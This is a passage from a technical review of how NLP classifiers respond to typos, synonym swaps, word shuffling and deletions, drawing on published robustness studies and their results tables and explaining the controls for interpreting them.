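Their insertions, deletions and repetitions never change the start or end of a word, which helps readers recognise it. Rawal and Toneva (2023), in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, swapped only inner letters and skipped stopwords and words of fewer than four letters. These exclusions concentrate the typos in content words, so one typo per text is a stronger edit under these rules than one typo in a randomly chosen word.

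A typo can also produce a different real word. The letters g and f are next to each other on the keyboard, so "good" can become "food", and a reader may no longer be able to tell what the opinion was. Checking the edited words against a dictionary catches most of these cases.

Random edits produce many misspellings that few people would make. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) distinguishes these synthetic errors from natural ones and from a hybrid kind, in which researchers insert real misspellings into other texts. The real misspellings can come from Wikipedia's edit history or from corrections to language learners' writing. With the hybrid kind, the tester gets realistic errors and still has a clean original for comparison.

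*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) objects that most published edits are "largely theoretical", and bases its own on the mistakes people make on a QWERTY keyboard. To estimate accuracy on users' messages, a tester needs the errors that users make, at the rate they make them. But artificial typos are enough to find out whether a classifier depends on spelling, provided people can still read the text.

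Typo rules for English may not suit other scripts. Korean groups its letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks, and each keystroke normally enters one jamo. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that real Korean typos therefore occur inside a syllable, whereas a program that swaps whole characters would move entire syllables. The accuracy of four language models fell steadily as edits to single jamo became heavier.

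### From one wrong letter to several tokens

A model with subword tokens processes each token as a unit, without direct access to its letters, so one wrong letter can replace a familiar token with several unrelated ones. *TokSuite* (2025), which compares tokenizers, gives the example of multilingual BERT, which has a single token for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into "doc" and "tro". *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", also a single token, which splits into "ass" and "sembly" when typed with a third s. "Sembly" is so rare that a model may have learned little about it. "Ass" is a common word with its own meaning, and it could act as a lexical cue in a classifier for offensive language.

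A model can represent a misspelt word very differently from its correct form. The misspellings survey describes a test of two French versions of BERT on 100 real misspellings from each of three fields. The average cosine similarity between the tokens of the misspelt and correct words was 39% for medical texts, 27% for emails and 19% for legal texts, where 100% means the vectors point the same way.

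*Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) compares BERT with PIXEL, a model that reads text as an image and so has no subword tokens. The paper trains both models on clean text and tests them on text with simulated typos. At a typo rate of 40%, BERT's inputs were almost 30% longer in tokens, while PIXEL's were about 1% shorter. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, BERT lost 20.4% of its original accuracy and PIXEL lost 3.5%. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT lost 23.7% and PIXEL lost 7.2%.

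These losses are percentages of each model's own accuracy, and PIXEL started lower. In a separate experiment with the same models, BERT reached 92.3% on SST-2 and PIXEL 85.9%. From those starting points, the typos would reduce BERT's accuracy to roughly 73% and PIXEL's to 83%, so PIXEL would still be more accurate on heavily misspelt text. The two models also differ in design and training data, so tokens may not explain the whole difference.

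A tester needs a matched control to separate the effect of the misspelling from the effect of the splitting. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) provides one. Its tokenizer splits "youneg", a typo for "young", into "you" and "neg". The control keeps the correct spelling but forces the tokenizer to split the word into the same number of pieces, for example "y" and "oung". The paper used this control to study a model's internal components, but it also works for predictions if the tester can feed tokens directly to the classifier. If splitting the correctly spelt word harms predictions as much as the typo does, the splitting is probably the cause.

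The effect of splitting words into several tokens is hard to isolate without such a control. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that language models generally do better on texts in which every word is a single token. But tokenizers mostly split rare words, and texts with rare words may be harder anyway. *TokSuite* finds that tokenizers with many whole-word tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos, because changing one letter alters less of the tokenization when the pieces are smaller. A typo test therefore measures the tokenizer and the classifier together.

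### Choosing a synonym

Many programs take synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets with a shared meaning. A word with several meanings belongs to several sets, and a program that ignores the rest of the sentence can pick a synonym from the wrong set. Rawal and Toneva illustrate synonym replacement with a comment that calls a game "a killer", which becomes "a slayer". In that comment "killer" is praise, but "slayer" shares only its violent sense. This change in meaning might justify a different output from a moderation model.

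Other substitutions keep the right sense but still damage the sentence, such as "diam" for "diameter" in Moradi and Samwald's question about a golf ball. In another question, "precious stone" became "valued rock". Each replacement is defensible by itself, but together they are no longer the usual name for a gem. Rawal and Toneva's example "A man laughs out loudly" also breaks a fixed phrase.

Word embeddings are a second source of synonyms. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) defines a word's synonyms as its k nearest neighbours within a set distance. But opposites such as "good" and "bad" also occur in similar contexts, so they can be close neighbours. A stricter distance limit reduces such errors but leaves some words with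 no synonyms.

Chavan, Patankar and colleagues (2023), in *SenTest*, replaced adjectives and adverbs, aiming to change 20% of the words in each text. They also tested typos, using neighbouring keys. These are the scores of their classifier built on MPNet, a language model for comparing sentences:

| Dataset | Average length | Original | Typos | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC questions | 10 words | 96.6% | 80.0% | 95.4% |
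| Tweets labelled by emotion | 19 words | 93.3% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 235 words | 93.8% | 91.1% | 93.2% |
| BBC News articles | 421 words | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.6% |

Neither edit hurt performance much on the long texts, probably because they repeat their evidence. The large loss on tweets after synonym replacement is harder to explain, and Chavan and colleagues do not offer an explanation. One likely reason is that adjectives such as "sad" or "scared" name the emotion that the classifier has to find. The replacement program chose neighbours in an embedding without considering the context, and a neighbour of one emotion word may name a different emotion. TREC questions contain few adjectives and adverbs, so the program may have changed very little in them. Without knowing what share of words it changed, we can't conclude from the 1.2-point loss on TREC that the classifier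 handles synonyms well.

The typo program also removed punctuation and capitals, so some of the loss in the typo column may come from that cleaning. The description of the synonym program mentions no such cleaning.

Newer methods look for a word that is a dictionary synonym and also fits the sentence. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) presents one such method, and people preferred its substitutes to those of a competing method. Its substitutes also reduced a text classifier's performance less, which the paper treats as evidence that they preserve meaning better. This is good evidence only if the classifier is reliable. A tester who wants to judge the classifier can't select synonyms by whether its output stays the same, because that would remove the failures under study.

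Human readers are the safest check, particularly since Tran's automatic judge approved only 74% of word-level edits. They should see a sample at every strength tested. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) tests a detector of AI-written text, whose accuracy falls gradually as WordNet synonyms replace more of the words. Such a decline can reflect both the classifier's dependence on the original words and the growing number of bad substitutions.

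### One edit per text in 2021

Moradi and Samwald fine-tuned four language models on clean text and tested each on edited text. Three of them, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, use subword tokens. The fourth, ELMo, is an older design that builds its representation of each word from the characters. The models are now mainly of historical interest, but the study covers an unusually wide range of edits. Its TREC task has 50 question types, and the scores below are F1 scores, which here are equivalent to accuracy. Each text received at most one edit:

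| Edit | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 93.1 | 92.0 | 84.8 |
| Letter inserted | 77.4 | 79.2 | 78.1 | 80.4 |
| Letter deleted | 76.2 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 78.5 |
| Neighbouring key | 76.1 | 76.3 | 76.5 | 74.7 |
| Letters swapped | 76.5 | 76.7 | 75.2 | 75.6 |
| Letter repeated | 78.8 | 80.8 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Letter case changed | 78.3 | 78.9 | 77.4 | 80.8 |
| Common misspelling | 58.4 | 60.5 | 61.5 | 61.9 |
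| Synonym | 65.7 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 75.1 |
| Word deleted | 75.1 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| Word repeated | 89.3 | 88.7 | 87.5 | 82.8 |
| A few words reordered | 74.5 | 78.5 | 83.1 | 62.9 |

For RoBERTa, a typical character edit lowered the score from 93.1 to between 76 and 81, about as much as deleting a whole word did. This is consistent with the model getting little information from a misspelt word, although the typos and deletions affected different words. Repeating a word, which leaves every token intact, lowered the score by only 4.4 points.

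ELMo had the lowest score on the original text, but typos lowered its score the least. Moradi and Samwald suggest that processing words as characters helped it. Reordering words lowered ELMo's score more than any other model's. XLNet's score fell the least after reordering, perhaps because its pretraining involves predicting words in many different orders. No model was the most robust to every edit, so a single robustness score would have hidden these differences.

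Common misspellings lowered scores the most, bringing RoBERTa down 32.6 points to 60.5. The program can apply this edit only to texts that contain a word on the Wikipedia list, and those texts may be harder than average. Moradi and Samwald don't report the original score on those texts alone, so the drop may not come entirely from the misspellings.

The synonym scores come from a smaller set that people had filtered. Three annotators read the results of synonym replacement, word deletion and negation, spending about a minute on each text. They corrected labels that no longer fitted and discarded texts that no longer made sense, until they had 200 for each dataset. To get 200 TREC questions with one synonym edit, they checked 239 and discarded 16%. With four edits, they checked 308 and discarded 35%.

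RoBERTa's score of 73.2 with synonyms is more convincing because the filtering removed the worst substitutions. With 200 questions, the 95% interval around it is about ±6 points, much less than the drop of almost 20. The comparison would be cleaner if the baseline were the original versions of the same 200 questions instead of the whole test set. "Diam" for "diameter" appears among the study's examples of model errors, so the annotators' standard was fairly generous.

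They didn't filter the reordered texts, but in their user study only 39% of the 400 judgements on reordering and the other risky edits were favourable, compared with 94% of the 600 on typos and other mild edits. So the typo scores are much better supported as measures of robustness than the reordering scores.

RoBERTa's average losses across the five tasks, in points, were:

| Task | Original score | One character edit | Four character edits | One word edit | Four word edits |
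|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.1 | 17.1 | 18.9 | 9.4 | 13.3 |
| Opinion in film reviews (SST) | 94.0 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 11.5 | 14.8 |
| Names in news stories (CoNLL-2003) | 93.3 | 12.4 | 16.7 | 11.0 | 14.3 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS) | 83.9 | 10.4 | 14.3 | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| Finding an answer (WikiQA) | 94.9 | 13.4 | 16.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |

The tasks use different measures, so points aren't comparable across rows. Within a row, the first character edit causes most of the loss and the next three add little, which is odd. On TREC, one edit leaves RoBERTa with 82% of its original score. If each further edit independently caused the same proportional loss, four edits would leave about 45% (0.82⁴), a score near 42, but the actual score was 74.2.

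Some questions may be misclassified after a single typo, wherever it falls, while the rest withstand several. Or the editing program may have changed something else in every text, such as its spacing. Moradi and Samwald don't discuss the pattern. A tester can rule out the second explanation by running the editing program with zero edits and checking that the scores match those for the original files.

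### Typos in multiple-choice questions

Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, tests newer models, but mainly on multiple-choice questions, where a language model reads a question with its options and gives the letter of an answer. This resembles classification because the set of outputs is fixed, but "A" doesn't mean the same thing from one question to the next, so the results are only indirect evidence about classifiers.

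The edits fall into four groups. The first changes words through typos, missing stopwords, extra spaces, and split or merged words. The second pads the question with quotation marks, spaces or new lines. The third adds text such as a persona, and the fourth paraphrases the question. One kind of paraphrase changes the vocabulary and is the closest of these edits to synonym replacement.

Romanou and colleagues count an edit as meaning-preserving if the question keeps the same answer and the edit removes nothing needed to find it. Three experts judged four kinds of edit (typos, stopword deletion, split words and merged words), with 35 examples of each on each of six benchmarks. GPT-5 judged 100 examples per edit on each benchmark and found five failures among 2,400. One kind of failure was a split in "greater than", which can change the logic of a question. The experts and GPT-5 agreed on 94%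 of cases.

This standard is weaker than requiring two texts to mean the same thing. A text with its stopwords deleted passes easily when the answer options reveal what the question was. But deleting stopwords can make a TREC question such as "Where did Mozart die?" impossible to classify, so the 99.8% pass rate doesn't apply to other tasks.

The next table gives average accuracy over the six benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt. The last column is the drop in accuracy when GPT-4o reworded the question with different vocabulary, so a negative number means accuracy rose.

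| Model and release date | Original | With typos | Loss from typos | Loss from new vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 78.64% | 74.36% | 4.28 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 73.97% | 64.65% | 9.32 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3 32B (April 2025) | 81.53% | 73.99% | 7.54 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B (April 2025) | 78.50% | 70.00% | 8.50 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 4B (April 2025) | 75.71% | 66.44% | 9.27 | 0.56 |
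| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 66.41% | 58.92% | 7.49 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) | 64.67% | 57.59% | 7.08 | −1.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) | 43.48% | 34.16% | 9.32 | −2.73 |

All eight models are more than a year old, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current systems. Although the typos were heavy, with a 50% chance for each word and a 50% setting for each character, the losses are smaller than RoBERTa's loss from a single typo on TREC. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but newer models seem to handle misspelling better.

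Typos hurt every model's performance more than new vocabulary did. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary losses were small because the models may handle rewording well, or because GPT-4o may have put the questions into more standard language that is easier to process. Two Llama models improved with the new vocabulary, which makes the second explanation plausible. A synonym test that uses a language model to write the replacements could therefore underestimate how much a classifier depends on particular words.

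Reasoning before answering helped only slightly. Typos, missing stopwords and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.79 points when it answered directly and by 2.38 points when it reasoned first.

Romanou and colleagues also report that a single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Many changes were small. Rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, and swapping two neighbours among six models lowers it to 0.94. With typos, the correlation averaged 0.82 across benchmarks, equivalent to about three separate swaps, and 0.95 when the prompt included worked examples. Typos do not change the six models' order in the averages above. Each condition ran only once, so some swaps between closely matched models may be noise.

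Some evidence suggests that the most accurate classifier isn't always the least sensitive to typos. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 open models on sorting short requests, such as "Set an alarm for 7am", by what the user wants. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 had the best overall accuracy, but typos reduced the performance of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the least. The study used only one random seed for the edits, so another seed might have put a different model first.

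### Splitting the variance between questions and edits

An average loss hides whether the same questions fail under every edit or different ones fail each time. Romanou and colleagues address this by splitting the variance in right and wrong answers into two parts, one for the difficulty of the questions and one for sensitivity to the edits. Suppose a model answers four versions of four questions, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

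| Question | Original | Typos | New vocabulary | Extra spaces | Share right | Variance within question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

Let Yᵢⱼ be the result for version j of question i, pᵢ the share of right answers on question i, and μ the share of right answers overall, here 9/16 or 0.5625. Each result's distance from the overall mean has two parts:

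Yᵢⱼ − μ = (Yᵢⱼ − pᵢ) + (pᵢ − μ)

Squaring this and averaging over the whole table gives the total variance. The squared sum includes the product 2(Yᵢⱼ − pᵢ)(pᵢ − μ), but this averages to zero, because the distances Yᵢⱼ − pᵢ cancel within each question. For results of 0 and 1, the variance within a question is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the total variance is μ(1 − μ). So:

μ(1 − μ) = average of (pᵢ − μ)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

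The first average measures differences in difficulty between questions, and the second measures sensitivity to the edits. In the example, they are 0.137 and 0.109, which add up to the total, 0.246. The brittleness score is the second average divided by the total, 0.109/0.246, or 44%.

This share was roughly half for most of the open models and lower, but still above 25%, for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. Removing questions 1 and 4 from the example raises the score from 44% to 93%, even though the model behaves exactly as before on the other two, because those two hardly differ in difficulty. Brittleness scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same questions and edits.

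Guessing also raises within-question variance. A model that doesn't know an answer may pick a different option for each version of the question and sometimes be right. On a four-option question, pure guessing gives a variance of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was one of two benchmarks on which the edits accounted for more than half of the variance. Romanou and colleagues take this as a sign that many models are similarly competent on it, but guessing seems at least as likely an explanation.

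Run-to-run noise is counted in the same part of the variance as the effect of the edits. A tester who ran each version several times could calculate a third part, the average variance between runs of an identical prompt, and remove it. Romanou and colleagues did not repeat runs this way, so they treat their figure as an upper limit on the effect of the edits. The score also doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another, or changes in confidence that leave the answer the same.

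### Models trained on scrambled letters

When typos greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy, the reason may be that it saw few misspellings in training. Rawal and Toneva looked for edits that left BERT's predictions almost unchanged, then gave the same edited texts to DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. DistilBERT's predictions were much less stable for typos than for synonyms. Rawal and Toneva suggest that both models learned about interchangeable words by filling in hidden words during pretraining, but saw few misspellings. They didn't test this explanation by changing the training data.

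Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, did train models on altered spelling. They kept the first and last letters of each word and put the inner letters in alphabetical order, so that "embedding" became "ebddeimng". They then trained small versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia, one on the normal text and one on the scrambled text, each with a tokenizer built for its own text. After fine-tuning, their average scores on the GLUE tasks were:

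| Pretraining text | Training steps | Average GLUE score | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 500,000 | 0.712 | 0.847 | 0.195 |
| Inner letters sorted | 500,000 | 0.675 | 0.785 | 0.106 |
| Inner letters sorted | 2,000,000 | 0.709 | 0.842 | 0.138 |
| All letters sorted | 500,000 | 0.694 | 0.858 | 0.072 |
| All letters sorted | 2,000,000 | 0.694 | 0.844 | 0.083 |

After four times as much training, the model that read words with sorted inner letters recovered 0.034 of the 0.037 it had lost. The normal model didn't get the extra training and might also have improved with it. Still, the result shows that a model can learn most of these tasks without the usual letter order. CoLA, the acceptability task, was the main exception. Sorting all the letters did less harm at first, but longer training didn't improve the results further.

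This works partly because few words become identical. In the British National Corpus, a collection of English texts, only 1,372 of about 1.1 million distinct words share a sorted form with another word, as "form" and "from" do. Some of them are very common, and together they occur about 2.5 million times. But context usually shows which word is meant. When Sperduti and Moreo hid such words in normal sentences, BERT picked the right candidate 96.6% of the time.

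The experiment doesn't include a model trained on normal text and tested on scrambled text, so it can't measure how much robustness the training added. Sorting is also easier to learn than random typos, because "people" always becomes "pelope", which the new tokenizer keeps as a single token, and the model can learn it like any other word. A random typo produces a different string each time, which the model may never have seen.

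A tester who can retrain the classifier can check whether its sensitivity to typos comes from the training data. The tester adds randomly misspelt copies of the training texts with their original labels, retrains the classifier, and repeats the typo test with new misspellings. If the flip rate falls sharply while accuracy on clean text stays the same, much of the original sensitivity came from the training data.

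## What large and small changes show

A single perturbation test is rarely enough to tell how a classifier works, because very different classifiers can give the same result. Trying several kinds of edit on the same texts narrows the possibilities. In this table, "large" and "small" are relative to the change from rerunning the classifier on the unedited texts and to the change from an equally heavy edit of another kind.

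| Result | Likely reading | Rival explanation | Control that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small under shuffling, large when a few words go | The classifier relies on lexical cues | The task rarely needs word order, so a careful reader would show the same pattern | Pairs with the same words in a different order and different labels |
| Large under shuffling, small when a few words go | It relies on word order | Shuffled text is unlike its training data | The same words in a new order that reads naturally |
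| Large under both | It relies on particular words and on their order | It reacts to any strange input, or many scores lie near the threshold | Retraining on edited text; mean absolute change beside the flip rate |
| Small under both | The texts repeat their evidence | It gives almost every text the same label, or its probabilities are saturated | Accuracy for each label; log-odds; heavier deletion |
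| Large under typos alone | It depends on exact spelling | The typos hit more important words than the other edits did, or produced misleading tokens | Deleting the same words; splitting the correctly spelt words |

Small changes in the results under every edit do not always mean that a classifier is robust. A classifier that labels every text "negative" never changes its answer, and it is 95% accurate if 95% of the test texts are negative. The problem shows up when accuracy is measured on the positive texts alone, where it is zero. In tasks with two texts, the classifier may also rely mostly on the unedited one, so the tester needs to edit each text in a separate run.

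### Does a small change mean the classifier doesn't understand?

Gupta, Pham, Taware and their colleagues all treated stable predictions on shuffled text as a sign that classifiers rely on superficial cues. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) lists three explanations that researchers have proposed for such results. The task may not require word order, the model may not rely on it, or shuffling may preserve the essential order information. Stable predictions therefore indicate a flaw only if the classifier ignores word order that the task requires.

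Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, examined how often word order is needed in English. Their program, IBIS, starts with a sentence's words in random order and searches for the order to which GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, assigns the highest probability. At each step it cuts the current version into pieces, tries many rearrangements, and keeps the most probable one if it scores higher than the current version. If IBIS usually recovers the original sentence, word order adds little information beyond the words themselves.

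The search worked well on short sentences. BLEU measures how many word sequences two texts share and is 100 for identical texts. The average score was between 75 and 82, depending on the source, for sentences of five to nine words without punctuation, but only 23 to 31 for sentences of 40 to 49 words. Three people also compared 250 Wikipedia sentences with the program's versions. They judged more than half of the pairs below 20 words to have a similar or identical meaning.

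Whitammer and colleagues conclude that the words of a sentence can rarely form another sentence with substantially different information. "Rarely" seems too strong, because these ratings are consistent with many short sentences having come out different or garbled. The program also searches only for the most probable order, so it can miss a less probable sentence with a different meaning. For example, the words of the toy review can form "The film was not bad, it was good", whichever version GPT-2 rates as more probable.

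Their test of next-word prediction is more convincing. They hid the order of the previous seven tokens from GPT-2, which left 5,040 possible orders. The true order was the most probable 83% of the time. Predicting the next word by weighting all the orders by their probability was 36.3% accurate, compared with 38.1% when the order was known.

They then fine-tuned BERT on normal text and tested it on GLUE in three versions. The figures are accuracies, except for CoLA, where they are correlations multiplied by 100:

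| Task | Original order | Random order | Order chosen with GPT-2 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: film-review opinions | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 | 5.3 of 11.2 |
| QNLI: does a passage answer a question? | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 | 11.6 of 15.9 |
| QQP: do two questions ask the same thing? | 87.3 | 72.3 | 84.4 | 12.1 of 15.0 |
| RTE: does a statement follow from a passage? | 64.8 | 56.5 | 64.8 | 8.3 of 8.3 |
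| CoLA: is the sentence acceptable English? | 58.2 | 0.4 | 39.2 | 38.8 of 57.8 |

IBIS receives only the words, so it can't add information about the original order. Any accuracy it restores was available from the words alone, and BERT lost it because random order is unfamiliar. The accuracy still missing is roughly the most that the original order could have contributed, since a better search might restore more.

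That remaining loss is 5.9 points on SST-2 and 4.3 on QNLI. Hessel and Schofield instead retrained BERT on shuffled text and found losses of 5.9 and 4.4. Two quite different methods therefore give similar estimates of how much word order contributes on these test sets, about four to six points. The ordinary shuffling test makes that contribution look two to four times as large.

Whitammer and colleagues also state that the words alone explain at least 94% of BERT's accuracy on SST-2. That figure includes the 50% accuracy expected from random guessing. Of the 41.9 percentage points BERT scores above that level, the words account for 36.0, or 86%.

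A small change under shuffling is mostly what a good classifier should show on these test sets, so it doesn't justify concluding that the model fails to understand language. It also doesn't show that the classifier would use word order when the answer depends on it, as RoBERTa's mistake about Phillips and Apollo illustrates. The results cover only English, and Whitammer and colleagues warn against extending them to languages with freer word order.

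### Human readers of scrambled sentences

People tolerate some scrambling too. In *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020) scanned people's brains while they read 12-word sentences one word at a time. Some sentences were normal, and others had up to seven random swaps of neighbouring words. After seven swaps, one sentence read "their last on they overwhelmed were day farewell by messages and gifts".

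In the first experiment, with 16 people, activity in the brain's language areas rose by 1.06% for normal sentences, 1.12% after seven swaps, and 0.33% for lists of unrelated words. The difference between normal and scrambled sentences was well within the margin of error. In a second experiment, with 32 people, moving related words far apart reduced the increase from 0.90% to 0.55%, close to the 0.44% for word lists.

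Readers did notice the disorder. When 76 other people rated how natural the sentences were on a seven-point scale, a single swap lowered the average rating by two points. Similarly, BERT could learn to recognise shuffled reviews in Taware and colleagues' experiment, but it mostly gave them the same labels as the originals.

The comparison is limited because the study measured brain activity rather than labels, and its seven swaps moved only about four of the twelve words, which is much less disruptive than a full shuffle. Mollica and colleagues nevertheless took their results to mean that the language areas combine nearby words into meanings without needing the correct order.

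In *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network*, Kauf, Kim and colleagues (2024) proposed another explanation, that readers repair the word order as they read. They showed people the scrambled sentences one word at a time and let them rearrange the words on the screen. People could mostly repair the local swaps, but had much more trouble with sentences in reverse order.

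In the scanner, backward sentences produced only about 67% of the normal response, while grammatical nonsense produced about 97%. Reversing a sentence keeps the same words next to each other, so the response should hardly change if readers only combine neighbouring words. These results are good evidence that the brain's language areas depend on grammatical structure, even though mild scrambling doesn't reduce their activity.

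A language model might also repair scrambled text internally. BERT evidently didn't do so fully on GLUE, because reordering the text with GPT-2 improved its results.

### Does a large change mean the classifier uses the feature?

A large change can also mislead. Even when repeated runs rule out chance, the classifier may be reacting to how much the edited text differs from its training data.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed how oddly models can behave on such text. They measured a word's importance as the fall in the probability of the original answer when that word is missing:

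importance of word i = p(original answer | full text) − p(original answer | text without word i)

One test deleted the least important word, recalculated the importance of the others, and repeated this for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. A version that tried several deletions at each step often left only one or two words. For example, one model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a passage. When the question was cut to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

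People, by contrast, scored only 32 on the shortened passage questions, down from 81 on the originals. As a control, Feng and colleagues also cut each question to the same length by deleting random words. Crowd workers who compared the two short versions with the original showed little preference for either.

The model's answer when only "did" remained doesn't show that it relied on that word to answer the full question. Feng and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence, since the models had never learned to be unsure about fragments. A word's importance also depended on which other words remained. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was deleted. The method uses the model's responses to choose each deletion, so it finds extreme cases and can't show how often random deletion has such effects.

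Further training made the models less certain about fragments. Questions about a passage could then be cut to an average of 5.0 words without changing the model's answer, compared with 2.3 before the training. Accuracy on full questions went from 77.4% to 78.0%.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make the objection more precise. They argue that for a single trained model, there is no need to separate the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar input, because changing the words changed the prediction either way. They worry that a model's reaction to unfamiliar input can depend on accidents of training, such as its random starting weights, instead of on anything it learned from the data.

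Suppose two copies of a classifier for single words both give "awful" a 0.05 probability of being positive. A tester replaces the word with a mask marker that was absent from the training data of both copies. If one copy happens to give the marker 0.50 and the other 0.10, the probability changes by 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second. "Awful" therefore appears nine times as important in the first copy, although both gave the word the same probability.

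The method of removing words also affects accuracy. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens from texts in five ways and measured the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa. With BERT on SST-2, replacing tokens with zeros gave accuracies up to 10.5 points lower than replacing them with the mask token. With RoBERTa, deleting tokens gave accuracies up to 4.7 points lower than leaving them in place but preventing the model from attending to them.

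### What retraining and matched controls can fix

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose adding stripped texts to the training data. They gave the model a second copy of each training text with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed and the label unchanged. This lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on stripped texts by up to 22.9 points. The differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

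Individual words also looked less important in the retrained models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, a random search for the most damaging deletions lowered confidence by an average of 55.8 points in ordinary models and 31.6 points in retrained ones. Much of the ordinary models' larger drop was probably a reaction to strange input, although the retrained models may also have learned to use other words.

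A classifier retrained on reduced input, as in the stopword experiments, can learn substitute patterns that are meaningless to people. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that pixels from the borders of pictures were enough to train and test image classifiers. High accuracy after retraining shows that the remaining input contains usable patterns, but these may be quirks of the dataset.

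The matched control for stopword removal deletes an equal number of other words. It avoids this problem because it leaves the classifier unchanged, but the match can be imperfect, since one set of deletions may damage the grammar more than the other.

Reversed sentences, which Kauf and colleagues used, could serve as a similar control for shuffling. The adjustable shuffle that Mayer Martins and colleagues used also produces reversed sentences when its setting θ is large and negative. If a classifier's predictions change under a random shuffle but not under reversal, it probably depends more on which words are close together than on which comes first.

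### Block sensitivity: how much should predictions change?

These controls help explain a change but don't show how large it should be, which depends on the task. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) measures a task's sensitivity by counting the separate parts of an input that could each, if altered, change the correct label.

Suppose three cues can each be present or absent. An "any cue" rule makes the label positive if at least one is present, while an "odd number" rule makes it positive if one or three are present. Sensitivity is the number of cues that would each flip the label if changed alone. Block sensitivity is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of one or more cues that would each flip the label if all the cues in the group changed together.

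| Cues present | "Any cue": sensitivity | "Any cue": block sensitivity | "Odd number": both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When all three cues are present, no single change affects the "any cue" rule, but removing all three does, so its block sensitivity is 1. A review that says "awful", "boring" and "waste" is a similar case. The "odd number" rule resembles stacked negations, where adding or removing any one "not" reverses the meaning.

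In real language, some replacements are much more likely than others. Hahn and colleagues therefore use a language model to sample replacements for a group of words P, and calculate the variance of the label score f, which runs from −1 to 1:

s(f, x, P) = Var(f(X)), where X matches the text x everywhere outside P

Block sensitivity is the largest sum of these variances over all ways of dividing the text into separate groups. It is 0.93 for "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", because when one adjective is replaced, the others make a negative replacement unlikely. It is 1.88 for "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", because a change in any one of three places can make the review negative.

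They also prove that if a simple classifier averages features from groups of at most k neighbouring words, its block sensitivity can't exceed 2L²C²k², however long the text is. C is the maximum size of a group's features, and L is the steepest rate at which the score changes with their average. Such a classifier can't fit a task that requires much higher sensitivity.

Across 15 tasks, sentiment had low block sensitivity, while RTE, MRPC (which asks whether two sentences mean the same) and a set of pronoun problems had the highest. On more sensitive tasks, a simple classifier that averages word vectors tended to improve less on always choosing the most common label (correlation −0.71). RoBERTa's improvement had almost no correlation with sensitivity (−0.05).

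Because the true labelling rule is unknown, Hahn and colleagues used a strong classifier, mostly RoBERTa, in its place. Their sensitivity estimates could be wrong if that classifier relied on shortcuts, so they also had people label the altered texts for SST-2 and RTE. Sensitivities calculated from the human labels correlated with the classifier-based ones at 0.85 and 0.91.

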